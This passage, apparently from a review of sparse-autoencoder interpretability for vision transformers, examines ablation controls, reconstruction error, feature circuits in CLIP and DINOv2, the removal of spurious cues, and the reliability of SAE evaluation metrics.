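Their alternative splits the activations into a smooth part s, which neighbouring patches should share, and a part for local details. It adds a penalty that grows when the smooth parts of neighbours differ:

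penalty = (μ/2) Σ w_ij ‖s_i − s_j‖²

The sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches i and j, where w_ij is the weight of each pair and μ is the overall strength of the term. A similar term encourages contrast between neighbouring patches in the part for local details.

They tested the method on DINOv2 with ADE20K's pixel-level annotations. For each category, they compared the F1 score of the best-matching feature with that of a linear classifier trained for the task. In one common SAE design, the feature's score rose from 57.5 to 65.4 percent of the classifier's. A measure of whether patches in the same region share features rose from 15.5 to 25.9. But the new SAE reconstructed the tokens less accurately, especially fine spatial detail.

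Pixel-level annotations separate a bird from its branch better than image-level annotations do, because the bird and the branch cover different patches. But pixel-level annotations, like segmentation scores, can't show what makes a feature fire.

The new design might even worsen the location problem. It computes the smooth part of a patch's activations from the tokens of neighbouring patches, without using the patch's own token. A smooth feature can therefore fire on a patch of branch because the patches around it show a bird. This displacement is short, but it adds to any that self-attention has already caused. The penalty could also favour features that cover both the bird and the branch, since they appear side by side in so many pictures. Mencattini and colleagues' measurements don't rule this out for individual features. Editing out the bird and checking whether the activation on the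 branch remains would test it directly.

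## Whether the model uses the feature

Editing images can show what makes a feature fire, but even if the feature is named correctly, the model may not use it for a given prediction. An SAE is trained to reconstruct tokens, which contain a lot of information that a given prediction doesn't depend on.

Suppose a model's score for "coffee" is w·h, the sum of the entries of its final token h weighted by w. A feature with activation z and direction d adds z(w·d) to the score. A "checked cloth" feature with an activation of 5 and a w·d of 0 adds nothing, while a "coffee" feature with an activation of 1 and a w·d of 2 adds 2. The cloth feature could still correlate strongly with the class if most of the coffee photographs in a collection show a checked tablecloth.

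Lim and colleagues also found a difference between which features are active and how the model uses them. They compared CLIP with MaPLe, an adapted version that keeps CLIP's weights and adds trained tokens to its image and text inputs. On half the classes of a flower dataset, accuracy rose from 56.32 percent with CLIP to 88.07 percent with MaPLe, but the most active features for each class hardly changed. On average, 10.81 features per class were highly active in both models, and only 0.02 moved between high and low activity. In some cases, MaPLe classified a flower correctly from the same few features that led CLIP to a wrong answer. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly changes how active features map to classes. Satellite images were an exception, where an average of 4.1 features per class became highly active after adaptation.

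### The ablation test

An ablation test removes a feature from the model's tokens while the image stays the same:

1. Run the image through the model and record the output, for example the score for "coffee".
2. At a chosen layer, subtract the feature's contribution z_k d_k from every token. To scale the feature instead of removing it, change the contribution by some factor.
3. Pass the edited tokens through the remaining layers and record the new output.
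4. Do the same with control features and compare the changes.

The control matters because almost any edit changes the output a little. A random feature is the easiest control, but it is usually inactive. In the PatchSAE dictionary, about 149 of 49,152 features (0.3 percent) are active at an average token. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so any active feature looks important by comparison.

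A better control is active on the same image and removes a vector of about the same length:

specific effect = (drop without feature k) − (average drop without equally active features)

If removing "coffee" lowers the score by 3 and removing equally active features lowers it by 2.5 on average, only 0.5 of the drop is specific to "coffee".

### Reconstruction error

Some experiments replace each token with its SAE reconstruction, leaving out the chosen feature. This removes the feature but also introduces reconstruction error, because the reconstruction is never exact. CLIP classified 68.25 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly with its original tokens and 64.82 percent when Lim and colleagues substituted reconstructions that kept every feature. If removing one feature then lowered accuracy to 64.5 percent, a comparison with the original model would attribute a 3.75-point drop to the feature,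 although reconstruction error accounts for 3.43 of those points.

Stevens and colleagues avoid this by adding the error back, so that the token changes only by the edit, as in Gu and colleagues' method. But the error can contain part of the feature under test. The sparsity penalty pulls activations down during training, so the SAE might give an activation of 4 to a feature whose real strength in the token is 5. Removing the feature then leaves 1 in the token, and the test understates how much the model relies on the feature.

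An SAE can have a low average error and still lose information the model uses. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equal sparsity while each preserves something the other distorts. For example, one might have a small error in the first entry of a token, and the other an equal error in the second entry. Only the error in the first entry would affect a classifier that uses just that entry.

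### Features that compensate

Removing a feature can also have no effect because another feature supplies the same information. If a "cup" feature and a "saucer" feature are each enough for a high "coffee" score, a researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

The network's rescaling of tokens can hide an effect too. A token with the entries 3 and 4 has a length of 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives 0.6 and 0.8. If an ablation removes the first entry, the second becomes 1 after rescaling instead of 0.8, so whatever it represents counts for more. Later layers can also restore the missing content from other tokens, or from earlier copies in the same token that the edit did not touch.

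A null result from one ablation therefore means that the output didn't need the feature while everything else was in place. Removing features in groups reduces the problem of redundancy, but a drop then shows only that something in the group mattered. The result also depends on the output measured. For instance, Ro and colleagues removed features with unstable locations from CLIP with little effect on segmentation, but other tasks may still need those features.

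### Removing class features from CLIP

Lim and colleagues tested groups of features. For each ImageNet class, they counted how many patches in the training images activated each feature and ranked the features by this count. They then had CLIP classify images with only the top k features kept, or with only those features removed.

Removing a class's top features sharply reduced accuracy, and keeping more of them raised it. Removing the same number of random features, or of features common across the whole dataset, had little effect until the number was large. With every feature removed, accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, chance level for a thousand classes.

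This is good causal evidence that CLIP's predictions depend on some of the class-related features. The comparison with random features adds little, since most random features are inactive. The dataset-wide features are a better control because they are active. But a feature that fires for every class may push all images in a similar direction and so rarely change the predicted class. Features that are just as active on the image but typical of other classes would be a stricter control.

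The selection also depends on the class label. If each image's features come from the list for its true class, as the description suggests, keeping only those features gives CLIP information about the correct answer. The removal results don't have this advantage.

Some of the drop may also come from features for things that accompany a class, such as water for boats.

### Editing one feature at a time

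Stevens and colleagues edited individual features. For birds, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's class token, and the classifier reached 79.9 percent accuracy on 200 species. Besides the blue jay described earlier, they give three examples in which suppressing a feature changed the predicted species.

| Feature suppressed | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
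| Black necklace on the chest | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |

Any large enough disturbance can change the model's prediction from one species to a similar one, so a changed prediction alone would be weak evidence that the model uses the feature. In all three examples, though, the newly predicted species resembles the original but lacks the marking the feature is named for, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce that result three times. Stevens and colleagues found the features by browsing, and they report no average effect or comparison with other features, so the examples show that such edits can work but not how often.

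They also trained a linear classifier to label each patch of a scene using DINOv2's tokens, and it scored 35.1 mIoU on segmentation. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch, the classifier labelled the sand "earth, ground" or "water", and its other labels barely changed. Suppressing a "car" feature removed all the cars and a van from the predicted map, which suggests that "car" is too narrow a name for the feature. When they suppressed a "bed" feature, the classifier labelled the bedspread "table" and the pillows "pillow".

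Stevens and colleagues take the stability of the other patches as evidence that features are functionally independent. The strength of this evidence depends on how far they turned the feature down. Setting an activation to zero doesn't alter tokens where it was already zero, so most of the scene would stay the same whatever the feature represented. Pushing the activation below zero would change every token, which would make the stability more informative.

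As with the blue jay, these edits don't show where the evidence for a feature lies.

### Circuits of features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, traced how features in one layer contribute to features in the next. They trained SAEs on eleven layers each of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on class labels, then annotated 200 features per layer by hand, 6,600 in total.

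In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. Early features mostly represented colours and lines, and late ones represented objects and their parts. The annotators saw each feature's most active patch along with the whole image, which they found helpful. But if a feature fires on a patch away from its evidence, this display would encourage annotators to give it the wrong name.

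The residual replacement model represents the network as a graph. Each node is a feature in one layer, with its activation averaged over all tokens, and each edge connects it to a feature in the next layer. The estimated importance of an edge from feature u to feature d is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) (∂d/∂u) (u − u′)

Here m is the score for the chosen class relative to the average class, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. The formula estimates how much m would change through d if u were set to u′. To find a circuit, Kim, Kim and colleagues pick the most important features in the last layer, then the features that contribute most to those, and repeat this back to the first layer. For one photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit runs from features for green in the early layers to round shapes at layer 6, round fruit at layer 8 and a specific Granny Smith feature at layer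 9.

The edge scores are gradient estimates, so the circuits need an intervention to support a causal claim. Kim, Kim and colleagues ran two on 1,500 ImageNet images. One kept only the circuit and measured how much of the class score survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

The other removed the circuit by setting its features to their medians and measured how much of the score disappeared. The table gives both results as percentages, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

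| Model | Kept: random features | Kept: circuit | Lost: random features | Lost: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 30.2 | 94.1 | 78.1 | 99.6 |
| DINOv2 | 27.5 | 85.1 | 90.1 | 99.8 |
| CLIP | 27.0 | 82.3 | 84.4 | 99.7 |

Removing the circuit lowered the models' score by 99 percent, but removing random features lowered it by 78 to 90 percent, so the removal test is weaker evidence for the circuit than it seems. Keeping only the circuit is the more convincing test here, because keeping only random features preserved less than a third of the score.

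In a third test, they removed circuit features in one layer and measured how far the circuit's features in later layers fell. The circuits scored about 54 percent and random features 31 to 36 percent, so the estimated connections reflect some real influence. But because the graph averages over tokens, it doesn't show where in the image that influence comes from.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

In this field, "spurious" can describe a problem with a model or with an explanation of it. A model has learned a spurious correlation if it relies on a cue that often accompanies a class but isn't part of it, such as graffiti on freight cars. An explanation contains a spurious attribution if it credits a feature to the wrong cue. A model can rely on graffiti while researchers describe the responsible feature correctly, or it can rely on sound evidence that researchers mistake for graffiti.

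Kim, Kim and colleagues used their circuits to correct spurious correlations in seven ImageNet classes. In the circuit from a single "freight car" image, three features (graffiti, container and wheel) contributed to a freight car feature in the last layer. The researchers removed the graffiti feature and the suspicious feature in each of the other six classes.

They measured how well the class score separated images of the real class from images with only the misleading cue. The average AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9 to 84.8 percent.

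The rise in AUC is good evidence that the edits reduced the model's reliance on misleading cues. It also suggests that most of the labels were close enough to be useful. But the procedure could fail if a label were wrong, and graffiti is easy to mislabel because it covers the side of the container. A feature that responds to the container's metal panels could have its brightest patches on the graffiti, and its top images could all show painted cars. Even an attribution map that picked out the right patches would not show whether the feature responds to the paint or to the metal beneath it.

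Suppose a researcher labels the container feature "graffiti" and removes it. In this invented example, the score for "freight car" is the sum of three features.

| Image | Graffiti | Container | Wheel | Score | Graffiti removed | Container removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean freight car | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Wall with graffiti | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The original model ranks the wall above the freight car. Removing the graffiti feature corrects the ranking. Removing the container feature makes the error worse, because the model loses evidence of freight cars but still responds to graffiti.

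An ablation test on photographs of painted freight cars wouldn't reveal that a feature called "graffiti" actually responds to the container. Removing the feature lowers the score on those photographs, as the researcher would expect if the label were right. Images with graffiti but no freight car would reveal the mistake, which is why the AUC is more useful here. The average AUC over seven classes can still hide a decline in one of them, so the AUC for each class would be worth reporting.

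Overall accuracy is a poor check for damage to the seven classes. If the evaluation used the standard 50,000 validation images, only 350 of them belong to these classes. A drop of 0.1 points is about 50 images, so even serious damage to these classes would barely change overall accuracy.

"Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 could lead to the same mistake. Someone who wants a rabbit classifier to ignore the background might remove the feature that fires on the grass around the animal. If Fel and colleagues are right that the evidence for this feature comes from the rabbit, the classifier would lose information about the rabbit.

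### Do interpretability scores predict use?

Ablating every feature in a large dictionary takes a lot of compute, and recent evaluations give little reason to expect that a score that needs less compute could identify the features or SAEs that matter.

*ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng) compares 60 SAEs, trained on five image models of the same size, on seven metrics. The choice of image model explained more than 60 percent of the variation on five of the metrics, and over 90 percent on three of those. The SAE's settings were the main factor only for reconstruction error. A high score may therefore reflect the image model more than the SAE.

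Gohil and colleagues also found that monosemanticity didn't predict how well features supported fine-grained classification. A feature can fire consistently on birds, for example, without helping to tell one species from another. Across image models, reconstruction error and the preservation of task performance had a rank correlation of −0.70, which they describe as a substantial divergence. That reading is correct only if higher scores are better on both measures. If a higher reconstruction score meant more error, −0.70 would indicate that the measures agree.

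*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) gives clearer evidence against relying on reconstruction. SAEs for a baseline with random weights explained 59 to 92 percent of the variance, about as much as SAEs for two trained models. But on anatomical classification, the random baseline had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65, while the trained models reached about 0.91 without an SAE. The best SAEs kept over 90 percent of the trained models' performance.

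Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven metrics across 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset. Only three of the 21 pairs of metrics had correlations stronger than 0.6, and only one of those correlations was in the direction the researchers expected. The SAE with the best monosemanticity score (0.106) scored 0.16 on the automated test of its labels, while the SAE with the best label score (0.43) had a monosemanticity score of 0.001. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only 27 combinations, many of which shared a model or dataset. None of the seven metrics measures how removing a feature changes an output, so the study can't show which of them, if any, predicts whether the model uses a feature.

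Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers compute the scores. The monosemanticity score depends on a separate measure of image similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that the score rises when the model used to measure similarity places all images close together. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), features of the video model VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and features of DINOv2 scored 0.32 to 0.37 when each model was used to measure similarity for its own features. The gap was not stable when CLIP was used for both.

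Looking at the features doesn't always settle the question either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the top images of trained and random SAEs for CLIP. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearly more coherent, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

Scores based on interventions also need checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) audits SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs in language models. Two of SAEBench's metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, remove features and measure the effect on simple classifiers. Chanin tested whether the metrics gave stable results when repeated on the same SAE, matched the known quality of artificial SAEs, and registered improvement during training. Both metrics failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them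 to evaluate SAEs. The audit doesn't cover vision models, but it is a reason to run the same checks before using a debiasing score to choose between vision SAEs.
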